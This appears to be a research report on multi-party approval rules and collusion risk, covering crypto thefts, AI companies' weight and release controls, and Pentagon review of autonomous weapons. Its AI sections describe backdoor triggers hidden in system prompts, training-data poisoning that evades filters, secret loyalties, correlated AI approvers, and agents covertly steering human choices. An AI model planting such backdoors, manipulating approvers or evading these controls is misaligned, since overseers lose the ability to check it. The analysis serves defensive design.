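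So the thieves did not have to corrupt a signer or steal a key. Employing the three signers at three different companies would not have helped if they all used the same application. A designer can find this kind of dependence by grouping keyholders according to the tools and information they rely on. Bybit's three signers all fall into one group, so whoever controls the display can obtain all three signatures.

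A signer who checks the request by other means breaks this dependence. If each of the three signers had an independent 50% chance of noticing the deception and raising the alarm, the deception would succeed one time in eight. Requiring a fourth signer would cut that to one in 16. But if they all check with the supplier, their checks amount to one. On the day of the theft, Safe's team said it was confident that nobody had exploited its official application. Bybit's investigators concluded the opposite within a week.

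The 50% figure is probably optimistic. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) conclude in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers trusted the display and did not carefully check what they were signing. The underlying data was hard to read, and Bybit had legitimately approved a similar-looking transaction the month before. Rivas et al. expect people to keep signing without checking, and suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with a fixed policy. The Wilson Center suggests showing signers where the money will go before they approve a transaction, and delaying large withdrawals. These measures would give the existing signers a better chance of refusing a bad transaction, without adding more signers.

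### Signatures obtained by deception in 2026

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a financial platform on the Solana blockchain. They had taken over the administrative powers of its five-member Security Council, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Garcia (2026) reported that industry experts suspected North Korea.

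The security company BlockSec reconstructed the theft from public blockchain data before Drift had published a full account. In this reconstruction, the attacker used misleading requests to get two of the five council members to sign in advance, then held the signatures until everything was ready. The members had approved a change in who controlled the rules, so the attacker could use the council's powers to loosen the platform's withdrawal limits and empty it without further approvals.

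The council's low threshold helped the attacker. If each of five members has a 20% chance of falling for a misleading request and nobody warns the others, an attacker can deceive at least two of them about 26% of the time, but at least three only 6% of the time. It also helped that signatures stayed valid until the attacker used them. If they had expired within minutes, the attacker would have had to deceive both members at nearly the same time.

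The theft from KelpDAO's bridge on April 18 is more like Bybit's. According to LayerZero, which ran the bridge's verifier, the thieves tampered with data the verifier relied on and took about $292 million. No other verifier had to agree. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* reports that LayerZero later conceded it should not have been the only verifier for such large sums, and stopped supporting such arrangements. A second verifier would have helped only if it got its data from a source the thieves had not tampered with.

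The largest theft of the year involved no human approval. On October 29, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, whose own systems signed every transaction, according to Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes. Exchanges let software authorize payments from some wallets so that customers can withdraw money quickly. Ronin's old bridge also paid withdrawals without human review. Its 2022 redesign added that review, but only for withdrawals of $10 million or more.

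## Frontier AI companies: who must approve access to a model or a change to it

AI companies protect their models with approval rules similar to those Ronin and Bybit used to protect money. But at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, one employee acting alone was once able to change what a chatbot told the public.

### Two changes to Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, works from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives in addition to each user's question. Editing a prompt takes a few lines of text and no retraining. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the company blamed a recruit from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, said that the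 employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as The Independent reported. He added that Musk was not involved at any point, according to Latin Times.

On May 14 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. This time the company had a code review process for prompt changes, but xAI said someone had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

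IT-Online quotes xAI's promises to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems with Grok's answers. Two months later, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress were still asking which checks the company had put in place.

In February the threshold was one, since the employee needed nobody's agreement. In May it was presumably two on paper, an author and a reviewer, but if one person got around the review, it was still one in practice. If authors can skip review, it only stops those who follow the rules. A company can prevent this by having the system that runs the model reject any prompt without a recorded approval from someone other than its author.

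Publishing the prompts helps outsiders detect a bad change, as long as Grok is using the published text. Users caught the February change because xAI had chosen not to hide its prompts. But a prompt can do harm without looking suspicious. *AI Integrity* warns that someone could put the trigger phrase for a backdoor into a system prompt. Readers might see only an odd choice of words, while the model switched to behavior that someone had trained into it months earlier.

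### Reading and copying the weights

xAI reversed the May change within days, but a company can't take back stolen weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can remove its safeguards with relatively few training examples, according to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*.

Most current thinking about protecting weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the American research organization RAND (2024) defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Level 3 (SL3) covers employees acting against their company, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND considered only theft and copying, not tampering with a model or misusing it through legitimate access, which might be all a usurper needs.

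One of the main measures at SL3 is to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The number matters even if access requires two people, because a larger group is more likely to include at least two who are corruptible. The table gives this probability for the people who can approve access, using the binomial formula and assuming they are independent.

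| People who can approve | If 1% are corruptible | If 5% are corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 26% |
| 100 | 26% | 96% |

If 100 people can approve a request, a two-person rule relies mostly on it being hard for a usurper to find two who would collude. RAND suggests giving most staff an interface that lets them use the model weights but not copy them, to ease the conflict between security and productivity.

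*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft that begins to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It was written for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it does not describe what any company does today. Unlike RAND's work, it covers tampering as well as theft.

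The draft builds on the U.S. government's standard catalog of security controls, which calls for "dual authorization", or approval by two authorized people, for actions that each organization chooses. Thiergart and colleagues tell AI companies to apply it especially to operations on their most sensitive models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian, someone at the highest of five personnel levels. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a key between two people, as in Shamir's scheme, or by using software that waits for both approvals.

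The other approver need not be a custodian. Suppose that 50 people can approve an operation, that five of them are custodians, and that each person has a 5% chance of being corruptible. If any two of them could approve it, the chance of a corruptible pair would be 72%. Requiring one custodian lowers that chance to 21%. A company with enough custodians could require both approvers to be custodians, which would lower it to 2.3%, about a ninth of the chance with one.

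A two-person rule also applies to the rooms that house these systems. Only custodians may enter unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A custodian must continuously escort anyone else, including staff at the next level down.

Every employee fills in a background form modeled on the one for government security clearances. Employees at the top two levels also go through interviews, and custodians undergo a new check every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents, which they give as one reason for dual authorization.

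The government catalog suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. As with the missile crews, rotation alone lets plotters wait for a shift together. If a company picks two of 20 approvers at random each working day, two plotters among the 20 have a 73% chance of being on duty together at least once in a year of 250 working days. Drawing the approvers only after someone has submitted a request would be safer. The chance that a given request goes to both plotters is then one in 190, and at least one honest person sees each failed attempt.

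The draft also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the isolated part of the network where the weights are stored. Like the cap on withdrawals at Ronin, this limit does not depend on anyone's honesty and still works if the approval rule fails. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were one gigabyte a day, copying it over the network would take about 1,000 days. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which approvers and guards can look for.

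Gekker and colleagues describe a further step, a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model internally, much as a hardware security module uses the internet's root key without revealing it. Such a device is probably several years away, and it would need its own approval rule because someone has to create, hold and replace the keys that control it.

### Releasing a model or changing its training

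Someone trying to seize power may not need a copy of the model's weights. An executive can use the model on the company's own computers, and a secret loyalty added in training is present wherever the company deploys the model. Controls on copying the weights do little to prevent either.

*AI Integrity* recommends multi-party authorization for putting a model into production, changing a training dataset, and updating the filters that remove harmful data. It does not set a number of approvers for these actions, so two would satisfy it.

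For releases, the paper adds a check that the deployed model is the one the approvers authorized. Otherwise, an insider could wait for the approvals and then replace the weights with an altered version. The approvers authorize a model with a particular hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file is altered. Someone independent later confirms that the model in service has the same hash. Bybit's signers lacked this kind of protection. The company should also record who approved the release, what tests it ran and how the model is supposed to behave.

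Changes to training data are harder for approvers to judge. *AI Integrity* cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of various sizes. Those documents contained about 290,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The paper estimates that a very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the malicious documents would make up about three billionths of its training data. A rule that required approval only for large changes to a dataset would miss them.

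Careful approvers could also miss poisoned training data. In a test of an attack called Phantom Transfer, researchers told an AI model exactly how a dataset had been poisoned and what behavior to look for, but it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. If human approvers do no better, an engineer who prepares the data can plant a hidden loyalty in a model without recruiting anyone else. Requiring five honest approvers instead of two would not help if none of them can detect the poisoning.

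This kind of attack often needs an insider, because companies draw most of the data for the final stages of training from private sources. According to *AI Integrity*, companies probably check this data less strictly than text from the public internet. The paper suggests dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system well enough to evade it, but acknowledges that this concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it.

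The company can't use a hash to check a model during training, because the weights change constantly. It could make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could run it again with the approved data and compare the results. It could also save a full record of every step, but this would probably take too much storage. Until companies solve this problem, researchers with direct access to the training run can act with little supervision between the approval before training and the approval before release.

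### What the companies disclose

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, collected public descriptions of internal controls at leading AI companies. Two risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026 list multi-party access controls for its most sensitive assets. In these reports, Anthropic claims protection against unsophisticated insiders and non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or nation-states. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe security against external and internal adversaries, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Carlucci and colleagues' summary of these controls doesn't give the number of approvers for any of the companies.

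Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders means it does not claim that its controls would stop the people best placed to seize power from inside. A senior engineer who helped build the controls, or an executive who can get them changed, would surely count as sophisticated. The exclusion is candid, and more useful to outsiders than a general promise to guard against internal adversaries.

People still decide whether to train or deploy a model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual decision-makers as chief executives, chief scientists, officers responsible for safety policy, and safety committees. A committee with many members raises the number of people who would have to collude only if the chief executive needs its consent and can't replace its members.

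For some decisions, one person may be enough. Carlucci and colleagues modeled a typical AI company from the public documents. At that company, an executive-level safety officer can authorize temporary internal use of an AI model before the full audit is complete. They found no named person with the matching power to cut a deployment back, though a cautious company would make it easier to stop a model than to release it.

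The public documents also name the mechanisms that enforce access rules but not the people who write those rules. Anyone who can edit the list of approvers or the list of permitted commands can get around the approvals. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the gaps they found are in the public record, and that the companies may have assigned these powers internally without disclosing it.

The law does not fill these gaps. California requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require companies to reveal how far they have delegated decisions to AI. Outside reviewers have also had limited success. The most extensive independent assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but its readers cannot see most of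 the decisive evidence.

### Two approvers under one chief executive

The table brings these rules together. Most of them are promises, drafts or recommendations.

| Action | Basis | Nominal count |
|---|---|---|
| Change Grok's system prompt | xAI's promise of May 2025 | 2 |
| Carry out an operation on the weights | Draft SL5 standard | 2, including a custodian |
| Be in a room with access to the weights | Draft SL5 standard | 2 |
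| Change training data or its filters | Researchers' recommendation | At least 2 |
| Put a model into production | Researchers' recommendation | At least 2 |
| Use a model internally before its full audit | Model of a typical company, based on public documents | 1 |

None of these provisions requires an approver from outside the company, or even two approvers with different superiors. If both approvers are employees who would follow the chief executive, their effective count is one, as with Sky Mavis's validators. *AI Integrity* adds that a senior leader can often present unusual access as a business need and may influence the reviews meant to check it. For example, a chief executive who asks two engineers for a version of the model without safeguards, claiming it is for a confidential government test, may get it without threatening anyone.

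A second approver is useful even if the chief executive could command both approvers. The designers of these rules were mostly worried about other threats. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a foreign state that could put the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into one operation. If such an attacker recruits one employee or steals one person's credentials, dual authorization forces it to do the same with a second person. The rule also catches mistakes. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 apparently meant well, and a colleague might have pointed out how the change would look.

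A second approver also provides some protection against a corrupt chief executive. The next table uses the formula from the Ronin case for keyholders with a common superior. It assumes that the chief executive and each approver have an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, and it varies the chance that an otherwise honest approver would go along with a corrupt chief executive.

| Chance that an honest approver goes along | Chance of misuse with one approver | Chance of misuse with two approvers |
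|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 9.8% | 5.2% |

A second approver makes misuse 20 times less likely if no one would go along with it, and almost five times less likely if half the staff would. Even if everyone would, the second approver roughly halves the risk, because one corrupt employee can't act alone. A company that now lets one person copy its weights should start requiring two, even if the rule is imperfect.

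The gain is much smaller if the chief executive is the usurper. If there is a 50% chance that an honest approver approves his request, both employees approve 28% of the time, and adding a third lowers this only to 14%. He can also replace approvers who refuse. If each has an even chance of refusing, he will have to remove an average of one person per position before he finds someone willing. Requiring more employees to approve therefore slows him down, but a keyholder he cannot dismiss could stop him.

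Each person the usurper removes for refusing knows what he asked for. Anthropic has a channel for anonymous reports that the company is breaking its safety policy, and California law protects whistleblowers. Refusal therefore has some value even if the usurper eventually gets his approvals, provided that those who refuse speak up in time and understand what they saw, which they might not if the request looked routine.

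To deal with pressure from above, RAND recommends that a company at SL4 vet its investors and other people in positions of influence, and give its security team the authority to refuse when others in the company ask it to compromise security. This authority would help a security chief resist pressure from a product manager, but it would help less against the chief executive, who could presumably revoke it.

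SL4 also includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. For example, a company could have someone ask an approver to skip a step, then record whether the approver agrees. Such tests would begin to replace the guessed 5% with a measurement, at least for small favors. They could not show how many employees would help their chief executive seize power, and frequent tests might damage the trust that makes colleagues willing to report one another.

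### An AI agent as the second approver

AI agents now do much of the work that these rules are supposed to control, and people can't keep up. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people examine about 50 of them. Gekker and colleagues expect that employees who must approve a stream of requests from agents will tire and start approving them without looking. A company under this pressure may be tempted to let one agent approve what another proposes, which would formally satisfy a two-approver rule.

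Gekker and colleagues argue that two AI reviewers give much weaker protection than two people would. Multi-party authorization works because the reviewers know different things and make different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data tend to have the same blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool them all. If a bad request gets past each reviewer 10% of the time, it gets past two independent reviewers 1% of the time, but past two copies of one model up to 10% of the time. Whoever controls the model's training and instructions also controls every copy. If that person has given the model a secret loyalty, every copy will approve. Gekker and colleagues therefore advise companies to rely on human reviewers, limits built into hardware, or mathematical proofs about what the software can do. One of them cofounded a company that sells oversight tools for AI agents, but the argument doesn't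 depend on those tools. An AI reviewer can still be useful if it can only object and its approval doesn't count towards the required two, because then it can't help a bad request through.

Requiring two people to approve a decision is not enough if they simply accept what an AI agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favor, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They propose that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and report how many the human approvers reject, much as U.S. airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The results would probably make approvers look somewhat more careful than they usually are, since people take more care when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues also want each company to list the decisions it will never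 leave to an AI agent, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or shutting one down. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions but has not yet said which ones.

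## Pentagon approval of autonomous weapons: several signatures under one president

The U.S. Defense Department divides its approval of autonomous weapons among four senior officials, one of them a military officer, who run different offices. All four serve under a president who can dismiss them. Similarly, two approvers at an AI company who both answer to the chief executive may be no more of a check than one.

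The Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The January 2023 edition seems to be the latest publicly available one.

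### Four officials and two reviews

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, three people must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The two reviews together require six approvals from four people. A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made would presumably need only the second review, so only three people would have to approve it.

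Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment while an operator supervises;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed systems, so an AI system that plans attacks but does not fire weapons needs no senior review.

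In the first review, the officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input. The officials also check the protections against tampering, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown that the weapon works under realistic conditions and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have finished their review.

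These findings protect against a weapon that malfunctions or that an outsider takes over. They offer little protection against a usurper in command, because the standard requires the weapon to do what its commander and operator intend. A drone that attacked a parliament as its commander wished would meet that part of the standard. The lawyers do consider domestic law, but they assess the weapon, not the person who will later give it orders.

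### Shorter routes to approval

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. The waiver also reduces the number of people a usurper lower in the department would have to recruit. In the table, as before, each official is assumed to have an independent 5% chance of being corruptible.

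| Route | Who must agree | People | Chance that they are all corruptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviews | Three under secretaries and the vice chairman | 4 | 1 in 160,000 |
| Review before fielding only | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | 3 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary and any one of the four | 2 | 1 in 108 |
| Change the directive | The secretary or the deputy secretary | 1 | 1 in 10 |

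A usurper is about 1,500 times more likely to be able to use the waiver than to get through the two reviews. If an under secretary would request the waiver because the deputy secretary wanted it, the waiver depends on the deputy secretary alone. The deputy secretary can also rewrite the rule, since Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 edition as deputy secretary.

The head of a weapons program might avoid the review without a waiver by classifying the weapon as exempt. Officials must document that decision, but the directive does not specify who makes it. A working group from the relevant offices advises only on request. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how the department intends to use it, which is easier to misstate than what the weapon can do. The program would still have to comply with the department's ordinary purchasing rules.

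Outsiders can't tell how well the review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. In 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Replacing the people who sign

A rogue program manager or general cannot dismiss an under secretary for refusing to sign, so each of the four signatures is a separate check on such a person unless one of the shorter routes is open. But the president appoints all four officials and the deputy secretary with the Senate's consent, and can remove any of them without it. The vice chairman has a four-year term but serves at the president's pleasure. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman's superior, General Charles Q. Brown, well before his own four-year term ended. The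 same evening, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was seeking new top lawyers for the Army, Navy and Air Force.

The president can temporarily fill a vacant post without waiting for the Senate's consent. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, an official's first assistant normally becomes the acting official immediately. The president can instead choose someone the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same department. Acting officials can usually serve for 210 days. Lawyers dispute whether the act applies when the president fires the official, so a president has reason to press for a resignation. The rules are less clear for the vice chairman, whose post was vacant for about a month in late 2021. But these officials' say over autonomous weapons comes only from the directive, so the secretary could assign a missing official's approval role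 to someone else.

President Nixon once overcame two officials' refusals in a few hours. On Saturday, October 20, 1973, he ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was seeking tapes of White House conversations. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Solicitor General Robert Bork, the third in line, became acting attorney general and signed the dismissal, which the White House announced that evening.

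Suppose each person a president asks has an 80% chance of refusing. If only three people could legally fill a post, all three would refuse about half the time. With 20 candidates, all of them would refuse about 1% of the time. A president would also choose people who seemed likely to agree. The number of possible replacements therefore matters more than the number of signatures, and very many people could replace the under secretaries.

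The public learned of the 1973 refusals at once, and the refusals had their effect afterwards. Within days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes, by early November there was a new special prosecutor, and the following August Nixon resigned. An under secretary who resigned over a secret weapon, though, might be unable to explain why, and the Pentagon's silence about individual reviews would make the resignation harder to interpret.

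Refusal is also more effective when the usurper has little time. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law late in the evening, and the parliament voted to end it about two and a half hours later. Several commanders had refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. The president had no time to replace them. Developing a weapon takes months or years, so if officials resist approving it, a president can wait for new ones.

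### Changing the directive

Forethought points out that the department could rescind the directive at any time. Nobody outside the executive branch has to agree. The 1973 case also depended on a departmental rule, which let the attorney general dismiss the special prosecutor only for "extraordinary improprieties". Bork revoked the rule three days after firing Cox. A federal judge ruled in November that the dismissal was illegal, but Cox did not get his job back. The Supreme Court held the next year that the department's rules on the new prosecutor had the force of law while they remained in effect. An official who wants to do lawfully what such a rule forbids therefore has to change it first, and in the Pentagon the secretary or deputy secretary can do that with a signature.

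A revision of the directive can have legitimate reasons. Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, considers an update sensible because the technology has changed so much. He gives this view in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where he and Nguyen, both former officials, assess Trump's order separately. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that a hasty revision could weaken the reviews and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. The order also requires a yearly review of the directive, which gives each administration a regular occasion to change the list of keyholders.

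Congress has begun to put parts of the process into law. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces a provision requiring the secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about each waiver within 30 days of issuing it, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The duty extends to any successor to the directive, but if the department rescinded the directive without replacing it, there would be no waivers to report. A usurper could also use the weapon within those 30 days, before any legislator hears of the waiver.

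A Senate committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the next annual defense law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the effect more narrowly, saying the bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill was apparently not yet final on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for it to include stronger provisions.

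If Congress wrote the four-signature requirement into law, a president could no longer abolish it through the secretary and would need majorities in both houses to repeal it. That would remove the easiest route in the table. The president could still replace the people who sign, unless the law also restricted who may serve in their place. Horowitz adds that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. The law would constrain such officials only to the extent that it was enforced.

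Cutting a safeguard's funding is a less visible way to weaken it. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's office of operational testing responsible for testing whether autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Approving a type and approving each use

The senior review approves a type of weapon, and commanders can then use it without going back to the four officials. The directive requires commanders to stay within the approval and follow the law of war. If someone substantially changes the weapon's software, mission, targets or surroundings, the officials must approve it again. Using a drone designed for a war overseas against protesters in an American city would surely count as such a change, but the directive does not require a lock that would stop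 a commander from doing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that changes caused by machine learning, such as retraining an AI model, require new testing. But they need new signatures only if someone decides that they are substantial.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, but its text requires only appropriate human judgment. An autonomous weapon by definition needs no further operator input once it is active, so one person's decision to activate a large group of them could lead to many attacks.

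Suppose that 20 commanders each control an approved weapon and that each has a 5% chance of being corruptible. The chance that at least one of them would misuse it is 64%, no matter how many officials approved that type of weapon. If each commander needed the consent of one particular officer outside the command before every mission, and that officer had the same 5% chance of being corruptible, the chance of misuse would fall to about 5%. Approving the type can keep a badly designed weapon out of service, but requiring approval for each use can also stop the misuse of a well-designed one.

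Requiring approval for each use also makes refusal more effective against a president. A president trying to seize power during a crisis has only hours, as South Korea's president did, and may not have time to dismiss one approver after another.

### Limiting how much force one person commands

Forethought suggests requiring multi-party authorization and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. It offers these as ideas for others to develop and gives no numbers.

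A limit would make the number of conspirators grow with the force they need. Suppose that a country has 10,000 armed drones, and that a plotter needs 1,000 of them, the tenth of an army that Davidson thought could be enough for a coup. If each commander is independently corruptible with a probability of 5%, the limit has this effect:

| Most drones one person may command | Commanders in the force | Commanders a plotter needs | Chance that enough are corruptible |
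|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 500 | 20 | 2 | 26% |
| 200 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.8% |

A lower limit helps in this example because the plotter needs 10% of the force and only 5% of commanders are corruptible. If 15% were corruptible, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 would raise the chance that there are enough corruptible commanders from 80% to about 94%. The lower limit would still have some value, because the plotter would have to find ten of them instead of one without being reported.

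A more serious problem is that commanders share superiors. Under the grouping rule from the Ronin case, ten commanders who would all obey one general count as one. The limit would work only if it applied to everyone who can give the drones orders, including generals and the president. That conflicts with how armies are organized, since senior officers direct everyone below them.

The Pentagon is bringing its scattered drone programs together under a four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo dated November 30 says the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the defense secretary can delegate authority as necessary. They describe the command's mission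 as mainly building and supplying unmanned systems quickly, and do not say who would order their use. If the same headquarters also controlled the software and credentials for all these weapons, it could become a single place from which to seize them.

### Keyholders whom the president cannot dismiss

Requiring approval from more executive branch officials would do little to constrain a president. The president can remove even the Defense Department's inspector general, who might otherwise be a natural approver. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

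Members of Congress are independent of the president, but the Constitution limits what they can approve. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot keep a veto over executive decisions and must pass a law to overrule one. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom only Congress can remove, in that case the head of the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. Forethought's proposals for oversight mostly avoid this obstacle because they rely on detection. Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI, software to report suspicious activity to a committee or court, and the GAO to gain more capacity to audit military AI.

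Judges are the most plausible outside keyholders. They hold office for life, and a special court already approves some of the government's most secret surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Its procedures partly address the objection about secrecy. They also allow for speed, since in an emergency the attorney general can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. Review after the fact would be much less useful for weapons, because a judge cannot undo an attack.

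No judge could approve the interception of a missile that arrives in seconds, and requiring approval could lose a war. Forethought takes this risk seriously and prefers safeguards that do not greatly weaken the military. An approval rule could instead apply to slower decisions, such as sending autonomous weapons to a new area or giving a large group of them a new objective. If any two of five judges on duty could approve, enough of them would almost always be available in ordinary times. The judges would have to work in different places, because an attack on the capital might otherwise make all five unavailable at once.

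The president's constitutional role as commander in chief raises a harder objection. A judge who could forbid an attack on a foreign army would share in command, so the courts might well strike down such a rule. The White House memorandum instead places accountability for AI within the chain of command. It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rules out AI companies as keyholders. Anthropic had tried to keep two contractual limits on its models, against their use for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Nguyen, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. The Pentagon replaced a company that refused, much as Nixon replaced Richardson when he refused.

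Nguyen argues that Congress should have the authority to set limits on military AI. Its case is strongest inside the United States, where it has long restricted the use of the army for law enforcement, although the Insurrection Act lets a president use troops against a rebellion. Geofencing, which Forethought also suggests, could enforce such a limit automatically. Autonomous weapons would not attack people on American territory without a code held by a court, much as the code for a nuclear weapon's permissive action link is kept from the weapon's custodians. Air defenses that shoot down incoming missiles and drones could remain exempt, as they already are from the senior review. The lock would still depend on whoever maintains the weapons' software. If the secretary could order an update that removed it, the weapons could attack without the court's approval.

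## The cases compared, and a threshold worked out for an AI company

The table compares the six cases. The count for a subordinate assumes that the person at the top is honest, while the count for the person at the top assumes that everyone below obeys.

| Case | Nominal count | Effective count, subordinate | Effective count, person at the top | Cheapest route | Prevents or reveals misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
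| Minuteman launch | 4 | 5 in peacetime: four officers and a source for the code | 1 | An authentic order | Prevents a rogue launch |
| Weapon with a PAL | 3 | 3, or 2 once the code is in the field | 1 | Early release of the code | Prevents misuse until the code is released |
| DNSSEC root key | 7 | 2 | 1 | Forcing the safes and drilling the boxes | Mostly reveals it |
| Ronin bridge, March 2022 | 5 | 1 | 1 | One company's systems and a leftover permission | Neither: a user's complaint exposed the theft |
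| Operation on an AI model's weights | 2, in a draft standard | 2, or 1 if staff can skip the review | 1 | A request from the chief executive | Meant to prevent it, but outsiders cannot check |
| New autonomous weapon | 4 | 1 | 1 | A change to the directive | Can stop a bad design, but not misuse of an approved one |

In all six cases, the person at the top needs nobody else's independent agreement. Britain's Thor missiles came closest to an exception, because the president and the prime minister each commanded only one of the two keyholders.

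The nominal count is a poor guide to how hard it is for a subordinate to arrange collusion. The root key has the highest nominal count, yet two people with a drill can reach it. A Minuteman launch nominally needs three fewer people but is harder for a subordinate to arrange, because the launch crews, like the custodians of a locked weapon, have to get a code from somewhere else. Each root-key site has everything a plotter needs, as Sky Mavis's systems did.

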